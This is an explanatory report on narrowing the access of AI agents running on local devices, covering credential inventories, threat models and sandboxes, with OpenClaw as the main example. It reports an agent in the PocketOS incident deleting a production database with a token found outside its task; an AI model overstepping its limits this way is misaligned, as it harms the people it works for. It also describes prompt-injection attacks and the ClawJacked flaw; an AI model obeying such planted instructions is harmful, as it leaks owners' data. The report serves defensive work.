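# Limiting what AI agents on local devices can reach: risks, threat models, permissions and sandboxes

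## What changes when an AI agent runs on your own device

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, without a person directing each step. It can send an email, move a file or open a lock itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for someone to read. Some agents run in data centres, and others run on edge devices, meaning hardware at or near the user, such as laptops, home servers, phones, robots and industrial controllers. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change, spend or operate, including what it gets through passwords and keys it can find. An agent on an edge device usually starts with the access of whoever installed it, so its reach is much wider than its work requires. Most methods for narrowing that reach come from ordinary computer security, and some are fifty years old, but they now have to work on a program whose actions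 nobody has written down in advance.

### How an agent works

The model in an agent, typically a large language model, takes in text and produces text. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, it cannot open a file or run a command on its own. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does this for it. The harness passes input to the model and can run or block the model's calls to tools, which are operations the harness offers, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message.

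*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on what the agent may access, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

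An agent can start acting without anyone at the keyboard. Six national cyber agencies explain in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that designers can give an agent triggers, which are conditions that prompt it to act. An incoming email can be a trigger.

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin (autumn 2026), divides each step an agent takes among three layers of software. The model chooses the step, the harness checks it against policy and routes it to a tool, and the operating system executes it with ordinary permissions. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. This is useful for limiting an agent, because the model's output is only a proposal until other software acts on it, and that software can block it. The harness also affects how well an agent works. In one test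 cited in the slides, an agent's score on 89 terminal tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100 after its developers changed only the harness. Knowing which model a deployment uses is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

Much of an agent's memory is text that the harness saves and later puts back into the prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own saved notes at the start of each session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces it with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on. If an owner types "leave the payroll folder alone" in the morning, the model may no longer have that instruction in the afternoon. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the harness loads every time. A rule that the harness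 or the operating system enforces is safer still, because it does not depend on the model reading it.

### Where the model runs and where its actions take effect

People call an agent "local" when its harness and tools run on their device, even though the model often runs elsewhere. Codex sends its prompts over the internet to a model service, whose address the user can change, and runs the resulting commands on the user's machine. Every request includes the whole conversation, with tool outputs, partly so that the service doesn't have to store anything between requests. If the agent opens a contract in its second step, the provider receives the text then and again at each later step, until the harness summarises the conversation. If the model issues a command to delete a file and the harness runs it, the file is deleted from the user's own device.

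Huq and Reyes, in *Agentic Edge AI*, describe robots, vehicles and security cameras in which a compact model on the device makes the urgent decisions and the cloud helps with heavy analysis when a connection is available. An office computer whose agent relies on a remote model depends far more on its connection.

The example from here on is an invented office, and any numbers attached to it are illustrative. Six people work there. The owner has put an agent on a small computer that stays on day and night. The agent runs under the owner's own login and uses a remote model. It answers mail about appointments, files invoices, and unlocks the front door for visitors who have booked. When a client writes to move a meeting to Thursday, the email starts the loop, and the agent sends four requests to the remote model. The first three responses direct it to read the calendar, change the entry, and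 reply to the client, all in the owner's name. The fourth reports that the task is finished.

### Four terms from computer security

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. The office agent holds a token that lets it open the owner's mailbox without the password.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. An agent filing an invoice should be able to write to the invoice folder but have no access to payroll. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says the rule's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It adds that the rule leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Both reasons hold even if there is no attacker and the program has no intentions of its own. The *least privilege*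 entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which is a fair description of an agent.

The rule is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can set its permissions before anyone installs it. A general-purpose agent has no fixed purpose, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on one entry in a project tracker, so the agent needs access only to that page and its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, the correct permissions change. The office is in a better position because its three tasks are standing ones, so the owner can write rules for them ahead of time.

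Prompt injection hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. An email asking the office for an appointment might also contain, in white text on a white background, an order to forward last month's invoices. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve it. He traces the problem to the way a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. The model lacks the separation between commands and data that largely ended SQL injection attacks on databases. Training and filters make an attack less likely to succeed, but he expects that no fix will remove the risk completely.

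A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less access tricks into using its access for them. For example, a stranger who cannot open an office door might write to an AI agent that can and trick it into opening the door. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler had permissions from both the user and the system, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

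The office agent is in the same position whenever it reads a stranger's mail with the owner's access. David C argues that an ordinary deputy can be fixed, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should focus on how much harm the confusion can cause. He cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the agent should not be able to open the door while it handles mail from someone who has no booking.

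### Why a local agent starts with too much access

The clearest official account of the problem is NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 about how organisations identify agents and authorise their actions. NIST says people commonly deploy agents on their own machines with local user accounts because it is convenient, but objects that this lets the agent impersonate the user and act with broad access. The post draws on public comments and talks with companies and other interested parties. It gives no figures for how many agents run this way or how often harm follows, so it is best read as expert judgement about a known kind of weakness.

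An operating system controls what a program may open largely according to the account the program runs under, so it treats an agent running under the owner's account as the owner. Anthropic writes of Claude Code's use of the terminal: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The harness may still ask for approval first, or block an action that a second program classes as risky. Without such a check, an office agent that needs one invoice folder can open every folder the owner can. If the agent deletes a file, the log shows that the owner's account deleted it. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who did what.

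Secrets stored on the device's disk are another risk. NIST defines a *credential* as something that ties an identity to a device or secret under its holder's control. Many of the keys that agents use don't meet this definition. An API key, a string of characters that one program sends to another to get service, works for anyone who has a copy. NIST finds such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and observes that local deployment encourages people to store long-lived keys in local files. The agent can also make new copies of secrets. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine, so a password that appears in a session is also saved in that file.

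A large company may at least know which agents it has. NIST notes that local deployments make a central register of agents hard to keep, and a six-person office probably has no administrator to keep one. If the owner leaves or forgets about the machine, nobody else knows what to switch off. NIST's follow-up of 27 October, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises, would have each agent carry an identity of its own, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST concedes that present standards do not yet fully meet all ten principles. (Its recent documents write "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones had AI, because a September 2026 executive order requires the term of federal agencies.)

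The office computer is also always on, so a hostile email can start the agent's loop at three in the morning, when nobody is there to notice an odd reply or an unlocked door. A person who uses an agent on a laptop is usually sitting in front of it, and closing the lid ends the work.

The six agencies conclude in the Australian guidance that agents should never have broad or unrestricted access and should be used only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, this rules out the door task and probably the invoice task. An owner who goes ahead with all three tasks has to compensate by limiting what each one can access.

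### Access the owner gives and access the agent finds

The owner gives an agent some resources on purpose, such as the mailbox, the invoice folder and the connection to the lock, and the agent finds others while working. Suppose a supplier puts its invoices behind a login page. The agent has no password for the page, so it searches the disk and finds a spreadsheet of all the owner's passwords. This can happen without an attacker, while the agent is still trying to file an invoice.

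PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in this way in April 2026. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, which took nine seconds. The latest backups were on the same volume. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the agent deleted the volume with a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane said he didn't know it could also delete volumes. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

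The agent's written "confession" drew most of the attention, but it is weak evidence, since a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation. The token matters more, because any list of what PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would have left it out. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find "orphaned credentials", keys that someone left behind, and use them to gain more access. An owner can narrow the access they gave by changing a setting, but to block access the agent might find, someone has to remove the stray keys or stop the agent from reading the places where they are stored.

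### What a cloud deployment would change

Running the whole agent in a data centre removes some of these problems. Claude Code can run locally or in the cloud, and Anthropic says cloud sessions run by default on infrastructure it manages and continue after the user closes the laptop. A saved configuration controls each session's network access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*. The session works on a copy of the user's code, away from the tax returns and saved passwords on the user's disk. NIST reports that many people expect cloud deployments to offer stronger protection, including hardware that can verify the software running on it and built-in separation between programs. NIST also expects local agents to remain in use, and recommends a hardened harness for them and perhaps a sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and network addresses a program can use.

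The advantages of running an agent locally, according to Huq and Reyes, are short delays, privacy and the ability to work offline. A self-driving vehicle needs control loops of under a tenth of a second, so it cannot wait for a distant server before it brakes. The office gains less, because appointment mail can wait several seconds and a remote model cannot unlock the door for anyone if the internet connection fails. With a remote model, files the agent never opens stay in the building, but the ones it reads go to the model's provider. Keeping those in the office as well would mean running the model there, and the largest models are impractical on small devices. Even with a local model, an agent with an open internet connection could send the files elsewhere.

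A cloud host collects many customers' secrets in one place. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that the intruder obtained and decrypted stored customer variables, the settings in which programs commonly keep their passwords and keys, from at most 1.85 per cent of workspaces, or about 100,000. A break-in at the office computer would expose only that office's secrets. However, Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit, and an office of six probably would not have noticed at all.

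Moving the office agent to a data centre would separate it from the owner's disk and any passwords stored there. The agent would still need access to the mailbox, the invoices and the lock to do its three tasks, and with a token that gives full access to the owner's mailbox, it could read as much mail as a local agent.

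## List everything the agent can reach

An inventory has to list everything the agent can open or operate, including what it could find, like the stray token at PocketOS, as well as what the owner gave it. This shows how much damage is possible. The inventory also has to list every channel through which someone can send the agent orders or content, to show who could cause that damage.

OpenClaw is free, open-source agent software that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It is a useful real example because its makers document where it stores its secrets and researchers have publicly examined its flaws.

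### The parts of OpenClaw

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It went viral in January 2026 as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* recounts that Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and the name changed to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw by the end of that week. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the project gained more than 100,000 stars in five days on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and version 2.0 came out on 30 August.

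Everything in OpenClaw passes through the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the host computer. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway connects to all the messaging apps and accepts connections from control panels and paired devices. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces a message through the system. For example, the Telegram component checks the sender against a list of permitted people and passes the message to the gateway, which queues it for the agent. The harness then starts the usual loop of prompts and tool calls. Some of those calls run in a sandbox, and the rest run directly on the computer with full access to its files.

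OpenClaw keeps its settings, long-term memory and skills in ordinary text files on the computer where it runs, according to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*. A skill is an add-on of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. The harness loads skill instructions at the start of a session and treats them like instructions from the owner, so anyone who can edit those files can instruct the agent.

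The owner can also pair other devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes, with the gateway. A paired phone can share its camera, screen and location, and a paired Mac can run commands that the gateway sends.

### What goes on the list

Listing what an agent can reach starts with knowing that the agent exists. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an opinion piece by a consultant at the security firm Arcova, suggests searching running processes, network logs and account records. An office of six can probably find its agents by asking everyone and checking each computer.

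Files are the easiest place to start. The list should include every folder the agent's account can open, even if the owner meant the agent to work in only one. It should also include the agent's own files. OpenClaw's security guide advises owners to assume that anything in the program's directory may contain secrets or private data. The directory holds transcripts of old sessions and copies of files the agent has handled in its sandboxes.

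Among programs, the terminal deserves its own line because it can start almost any other program. The web browser does too, because it keeps saved passwords and current logins in a folder called a profile. OpenClaw warns that a model controlling a browser can use every account that profile is logged in to. Schedulers are easy to overlook, but OpenClaw's agent can create a timed job that keeps running after the conversation ends.

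Credentials take the longest to list because they are scattered. OpenClaw publishes a map of where it stores its own, including the WhatsApp login, the Telegram, Discord and Slack tokens, and the keys for model providers. The owner also has to search places that have nothing to do with the agent, such as old configuration files and the folder for SSH keys, which log a user in to other computers. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports 205 attacks on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw. Attempts to collect credentials succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for all the attacks. The results show that the agent can reach keys in password files, SSH folders and program settings. They don't show how often an agent picks up a stray key in ordinary work, because these were deliberate attacks on one product.

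For each credential, the owner should write down what the issuing service lets its holder do. As PocketOS learned, this can be more than the credential was created for.

Attached devices include anything the computer controls by cable, radio or pairing. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats the gateway and its paired devices as one trust domain, and by default the agent can run commands on them without approval. If a laptop is paired with an agent on another machine, the laptop and its files therefore belong on the list.

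The last group is network services, meaning anything this computer can connect to over the office network or the internet, such as a shared drive or a database. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports database services on thousands of the machines running OpenClaw that were visible from the internet. The scan could not show whether those databases held real data or were empty tests.

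Next to each entry, the owner should note whether the agent can read it, change it, spend from it or operate it. Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that reads email to prepare for meetings. The agent needs a tool for reading email but not one for writing it.

User complaints suggest that too much access is a common fault. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies the weaknesses that OpenClaw users described in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. Access problems, such as broad permissions and exposed interfaces, were the largest group, at 184 of the 521 weaknesses (35.3 per cent). The sample contains only what users noticed and chose to write about, so it can't show how often each weakness leads to harm.

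### Who can send orders or content

OpenClaw treats who may trigger the agent and whose text the model reads as separate questions. By default, a stranger who messages the agent on a chat app receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. But when an approved person replies to a stranger's message or forwards it, the stranger's words also enter the prompt unless the owner changes another setting. Web pages, emails and attachments can also carry hostile instructions, even if only the owner can message the agent.

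Everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent shares all of its authority to use tools, which is acceptable among colleagues who trust one another but dangerous in a public chat room. OpenClaw says most failures are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It gives no figures, but the advisories filed against it, which are formal notices of security flaws, show the same weakness. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Just over half involved the gateway's connections (121) or the messaging channels (119). The channel flaws repeatedly arose because the software recognised permitted senders by details that people can change on the messaging platform. These totals depend on where researchers looked and what they found, so they don't measure what attackers used.

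In the office, the owner gives the agent orders through a chat window. The agent also reads email from anyone who has the address, calendar invitations, invoices and web pages. Skills and saved notes belong on the list too, because text in them can influence the agent long after it was written. Prompt injection can make the agent treat any of this content as orders. Kaspersky describes a demonstration by Matvey Kukuy, chief executive of Archestra.AI, who emailed hidden instructions to an inbox connected to OpenClaw and then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer. The attack required the agent to have access to both Kukuy's email and the key, so removing access to either one would have stopped it.

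### Calculating reach

The inventory of things supports an exact definition of reach. Let G be the set of things the owner has granted. For any set S, let C(S) be everything that the credentials stored in S would open. Start with R₀ = G and repeat this step until it adds nothing:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ C(Rₙ)

To find the agent's reach, R, we start with everything on the list, add whatever the credentials stored there open, and check each new entry for more credentials until there is nothing left to add. This process always ends because the number of accounts and machines is finite. The excess is everything in R that is not in N, the set of things the tasks need.

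The calculation for the invented office starts with 12 direct grants of access. Keys and logins don't get their own entries because the calculation already counts what they open. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Round | Source of the access | What it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The owner's grants | Invoice folder, payroll folder, client files, the owner's personal folder, terminal, browser, mailbox, calendar, model service, door lock, camera, printer | 12 |
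| 1 | Logins in the browser profile | Bank, accounting service, online shop, photo storage | 16 |
| 1 | A key in the personal folder | Backup server | 17 |
| 2 | Three keys on the backup server | Company website, web-domain account, old payroll service | 20 |
| 3 | No further credentials | Nothing | 20 |

The three tasks need five of these: the mailbox, the calendar, the invoice folder, the door lock and the model service. The other 15 are excess. The owner unintentionally gave the appointment assistant access to the bank by letting it use a browser that was already logged in.

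The calculation also shows which access to remove first. Deleting the key from the personal folder removes four entries, because the key was the agent's only way to reach the backup server and the three services behind it. Logging the browser out of the owner's accounts removes four more, including the bank. Together, these changes remove eight of the 15 excess entries and leave all three tasks working.

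The total is a crude measure. It gives the printer the same weight as the bank, and it would rise if the owner listed each client's folder separately. It also counts every key as one the agent can find and use, although a bank may ask for a code from the owner's phone before it makes a payment. But the total is probably too low in one respect. Many services reset forgotten passwords through an emailed link, so an agent that reads the mailbox may be able to enter accounts for which the computer holds no credential. The owner should look for those services and add them.

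### How many installations face the internet

OpenClaw's gateway has a web page from which the owner controls the agent. If that page is exposed to the internet, anyone can try to break in through it and gain the agent's access. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, a successful intruder gets the stored keys and tokens, the browser's logged-in sessions, and the ability to send messages as the owner.

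Published counts of exposed installations run from about 21,000 to well over 100,000, largely because the scans counted different things. In January, Censys, which scans the internet, searched for web pages with the control panel's title. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, also searched by page title at first, then by the panel's icon, which found many more. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted every installation that the security company Bitsight saw over nearly two weeks, including any that had gone offline by the end. In March, CyberDesserts searched Censys data for machines identified as running OpenClaw on four particular network ports. The highest figure from a named scanner is SecurityScorecard's, reported in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. The most recent figure is from Censys, reported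 in Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Scanner | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Pages with the panel's title | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Installations seen during the period | More than 30,000 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Pages with the panel's title | 24,034 |
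| February | SecurityScorecard | Pages with the panel's icon | 40,214 |
| February, later report | SecurityScorecard | Exposed installations | More than 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys data, searched by CyberDesserts | Machines identified as running OpenClaw on four ports | 63,070 |
| 7 April | Censys | Exposed control panels | 85,478 |

One scan can yield several totals. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations sharing 28,663 internet addresses, and 23,505 of them showed an active control panel. CyberDesserts compares February's count of 135,000 with its own 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53 per cent in six weeks, but the comparison is shaky because the counts come from different companies' scans. A week later Censys counted 85,478 panels, and the difference may be due to search methods as much as to real growth. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a report of more than 500,000 internet-facing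 installations in late March but does not explain how they were counted, so the figure is weak evidence.

The April count is the latest for OpenClaw alone, although Help Net Security published it in October. According to the same article, AI software from 44 products was exposed at 267,915 internet addresses in July 2026, up 63 per cent in nine months. The sources support an estimate of tens of thousands of OpenClaw panels exposed to the internet in spring 2026, but not a precise number for today.

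Censys found that most of the exposed panels it saw in January still required a token. Kaspersky reports that a separate scan in late January found nearly a thousand installations with no authentication. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly got into some unprotected systems and found Anthropic keys, Slack accounts and months of chat history. He could also run commands with full administrator rights.

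Sources disagree about how so many panels became visible. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard blames a default setting that accepts connections from any network, but Censys and OpenClaw's documentation describe a default that accepts connections only from the same computer. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to cloud deployment, mistakes in setting up containers (packaged environments for running software), and users' deliberate choices. If so, an owner who keeps the default and doesn't open the port won't appear in these scans. But as CyberDesserts points out, closing a port doesn't change what the agent itself can do.

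### ClawJacked

OpenClaw's designers relied on its gateway accepting connections only from the same computer to keep it safe. In February 2026, Oasis Security showed that any website could get around this restriction. The flaw, known as ClawJacked, arose from the assumption that a connection from the same computer must come from the owner.

A browser runs a web page's scripts on the visitor's computer. Browsers restrict many requests from a page to other addresses, but they let a script open a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, to a program on the same computer. When the owner visited a malicious page, its script could therefore connect to the gateway, and the connection appeared to be local. This made the browser a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its access on the attacker's behalf.

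The gateway still required a password, but it set no limit on wrong guesses from the computer it ran on and did not log them. Oasis Security's script made hundreds of guesses a second, enough to try a whole list of common passwords in under a second. Once it had the password, the script registered itself as a trusted device. The gateway normally requires the owner to approve a new device, but it approved local ones automatically. The attacker could then give the agent orders, read its settings and logs, and list every paired device, all without the owner seeing anything.

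OpenClaw fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report by releasing version 2026.2.25 in late February. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in Miggo's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4*, the new version checks which website a browser connection comes from, limits wrong password guesses from web pages, and no longer pairs these connections silently. The advisory is more measured than Oasis Security's account, saying an attack worked only if the owner used a password that could be guessed and opened the attacker's page. A long random token would have defeated the guessing. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 from the security firm VulnCheck.

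The same assumption caused trouble for some owners who put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on. Kaspersky explains that a badly configured proxy made every visitor look local, so the gateway let them in without a password. According to its current documentation, OpenClaw still allows direct connections from the same computer to pair automatically, as a convenience. Local connections therefore belong on the inventory's list of channels, as does every program on the computer that can make one on someone else's behalf.

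### Does a separate machine solve the problem?

Many people ran OpenClaw on a dedicated computer. Kaspersky reports that the resulting demand caused a shortage of Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, in several US shops. Steinberger had said that a much cheaper Raspberry Pi was enough, but buyers wanted a machine that stayed on all day and worked smoothly with Apple's other products.

Using a separate machine also has security benefits. It keeps the owner's files, including any keys among them, out of the agent's reach, and the owner can erase the machine if something goes wrong. Kaspersky advises running OpenClaw on a spare computer or a rented server rather than the main home or work machine. TechRadar's *AI agents like OpenClaw could do more harm than good* reports that Microsoft similarly advises against running it on standard personal or company devices.

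Suppose the office owner moves the agent to a new computer, copies over only the invoice folder, and signs in to the browser with the usual profile. The agent can no longer reach the payroll folder, client files or personal folder. The personal folder held the key to the backup server, so the agent also loses access to that server and the three services behind it. The total number of things it can reach falls from 20 to 13. It can still reach the bank, because the bank login is in the browser profile, which moved to the new computer.

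The owner can remove the bank and the other three services from the list by giving the agent a new browser profile that isn't logged in to any accounts. Nine entries remain, and the tasks need five of them. The other four include the camera and printer, which the agent can reach because the new computer is on the same office network.

OpenClaw's guidance recommends running a company's shared agent on a dedicated machine, under a dedicated user account, with separate browser profiles and online accounts. It warns against signing in to a personal Apple or Google account or a personal password manager on that machine. People who bought a Mac mini because it links to their other Apple devices have a strong reason to ignore that warning. Kaspersky similarly recommends using throwaway accounts for messaging apps and isolating the machine on the network.

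The exposure scans are also a reason not to rely on separate hardware alone. About half of the 63,070 installations that CyberDesserts found were on servers at the Chinese cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Those agents were on machines separate from their owners' laptops, but anyone on the internet could still find them. The office owner would also undo the separation by pairing a laptop with the new gateway so that the agent can run commands on it. The laptop's files and logins would then go back on the list, and the owner would have to redo the calculation.

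## Choose a threat model

An inventory shows what an agent could damage and who can get a message to it. A threat model narrows this to the dangers the owner will defend against. It lists who might cause harm, how, and to what, along with the assumptions the defence depends on.

Assumptions are easy to leave out of a threat model, and ClawJacked exploited one that OpenClaw's designers had made about local connections. The office owner might reasonably assume that the operating system is sound and the model's provider is honest, but not that the model will refuse a hostile instruction. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes the guidance "The model is never the control" from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

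Three office examples help compare the published threat models. In the first, a stranger emails to ask for an appointment and hides an instruction in the message telling the agent to reply with last month's invoices. In the second, the owner installs a skill that sorts invoices but also steals keys. In the third, a colleague who uses the agent to book meetings asks it for the payroll file.

### The published models

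The six national cyber agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026 sort the risks into five categories.

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than its job needs. In the agencies' example, an agent that approves purchases can open the finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits all that access and approves payments in the agent's name, so the logs look normal.
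- **Design and configuration:** someone set the system up badly. For instance, the software checks permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the old answer.
- **Behaviour:** the agent does something nobody intended, with or without an attacker. An agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** agents, tools and data sources depend on one another, so one agent's invented answer becomes another's input.
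- **Accountability:** nobody can work out afterwards which component or decision caused the harm.

This list suits an owner reviewing a plan for the first time, because it covers accidents and poor records as well as attacks. But its scenarios are invented, and the agencies don't estimate how often each kind of harm occurs. The categories also overlap, so an unvetted third-party component, for example, appears under both design and structure.

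OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for agents on 9 December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 experts contributed.

| Code | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions replace the agent's goal with an attacker's |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
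| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials or rights it should not have for the task |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or add-on changes what the agent does |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Hostile text in the agent's memory steers its later work |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents |
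| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident but false explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of these risks to real incidents or published exploits. The example closest to office work is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email to a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it reads the hidden text and sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

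The OWASP list works well as a design checklist, and an office with one agent can largely skip ASI07 and ASI08. Anyone who uses the codes in a contract or an audit should take them from OWASP's original list. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) includes a table under OWASP's name, but some of its categories, such as "Excessive Agent Autonomy", are not on OWASP's list.

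MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS calls an attacker's aim at each stage a tactic, such as getting in or stealing data, and calls the means a technique. MITRE (2026) applied ATLAS to OpenClaw in a study dated 9 February, which covers four attacks:

1. A researcher who found exposed control panels gained full control of an agent's container by typing requests into its chat window.
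2. Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and exploited flaws in the skill registry to make it look trustworthy. Its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.
3. A single click on a link let a web page connect to the local gateway, switch off requests for the owner's confirmation, and run commands outside the sandbox.
4. The security company HiddenLayer put a hidden prompt on a web page. It imitated the markers that control OpenClaw's model, so the agent ran a script without approval. The script added instructions to the agent's future prompts, and the attacker could then send new orders from a remote server.

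ATLAS is the most useful of these models for planning tests, because it breaks an attack into steps that a defender can try out and interrupt. The OpenClaw study has limits as evidence. Researchers carried out all four attacks, though MITRE classes some of the techniques, including the use of malicious third-party skills, as already seen in real attacks. The study lists countermeasures for malicious links, sandbox escapes and changes to the agent's settings as "still under investigation". Its descriptions of OpenClaw's weaknesses match Palo Alto Networks' table of 29 January almost word for word, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

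MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, its data, the agent framework, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of add-ons and other agents. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) goes through OpenClaw's code layer by layer and gives each threat a severity and a countermeasure. This helps someone who runs OpenClaw and can check its settings. For example, one of the listed threats is a setting that lets anyone message the agent without approval.

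However, the entries need checking against the running software. Huang writes that failed logins to the gateway trigger rate limits and lockouts, but days later ClawJacked showed that the gateway did not limit login guesses from the same computer. He also rates skill registry poisoning as only a medium threat, although investigators had counted more than a thousand malicious skills there two weeks earlier.

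Trend Micro's model, by Huq and Reyes, covers devices that sense and move. It has layers for sensing, decisions on the device, analysis in the cloud, learning, and physical action. The attacks it lists include inaudible voice commands, tampered model updates and forged orders to a motor. It best fits a robot, a camera or an industrial controller, and the office owner could use it for the door lock. It does not list hostile emails or malicious skills.

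Of the five models, an owner needs only the agencies' categories and the OWASP list to plan the office deployment, and can use ATLAS for tests later. Many of the entries have the same cause as prompt injection, which is the failure to separate commands from content. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

### The three-capability rule

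No agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack in which someone plants instructions in content the agent will read, the model follows them, and the agent collects private data and sends it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack.

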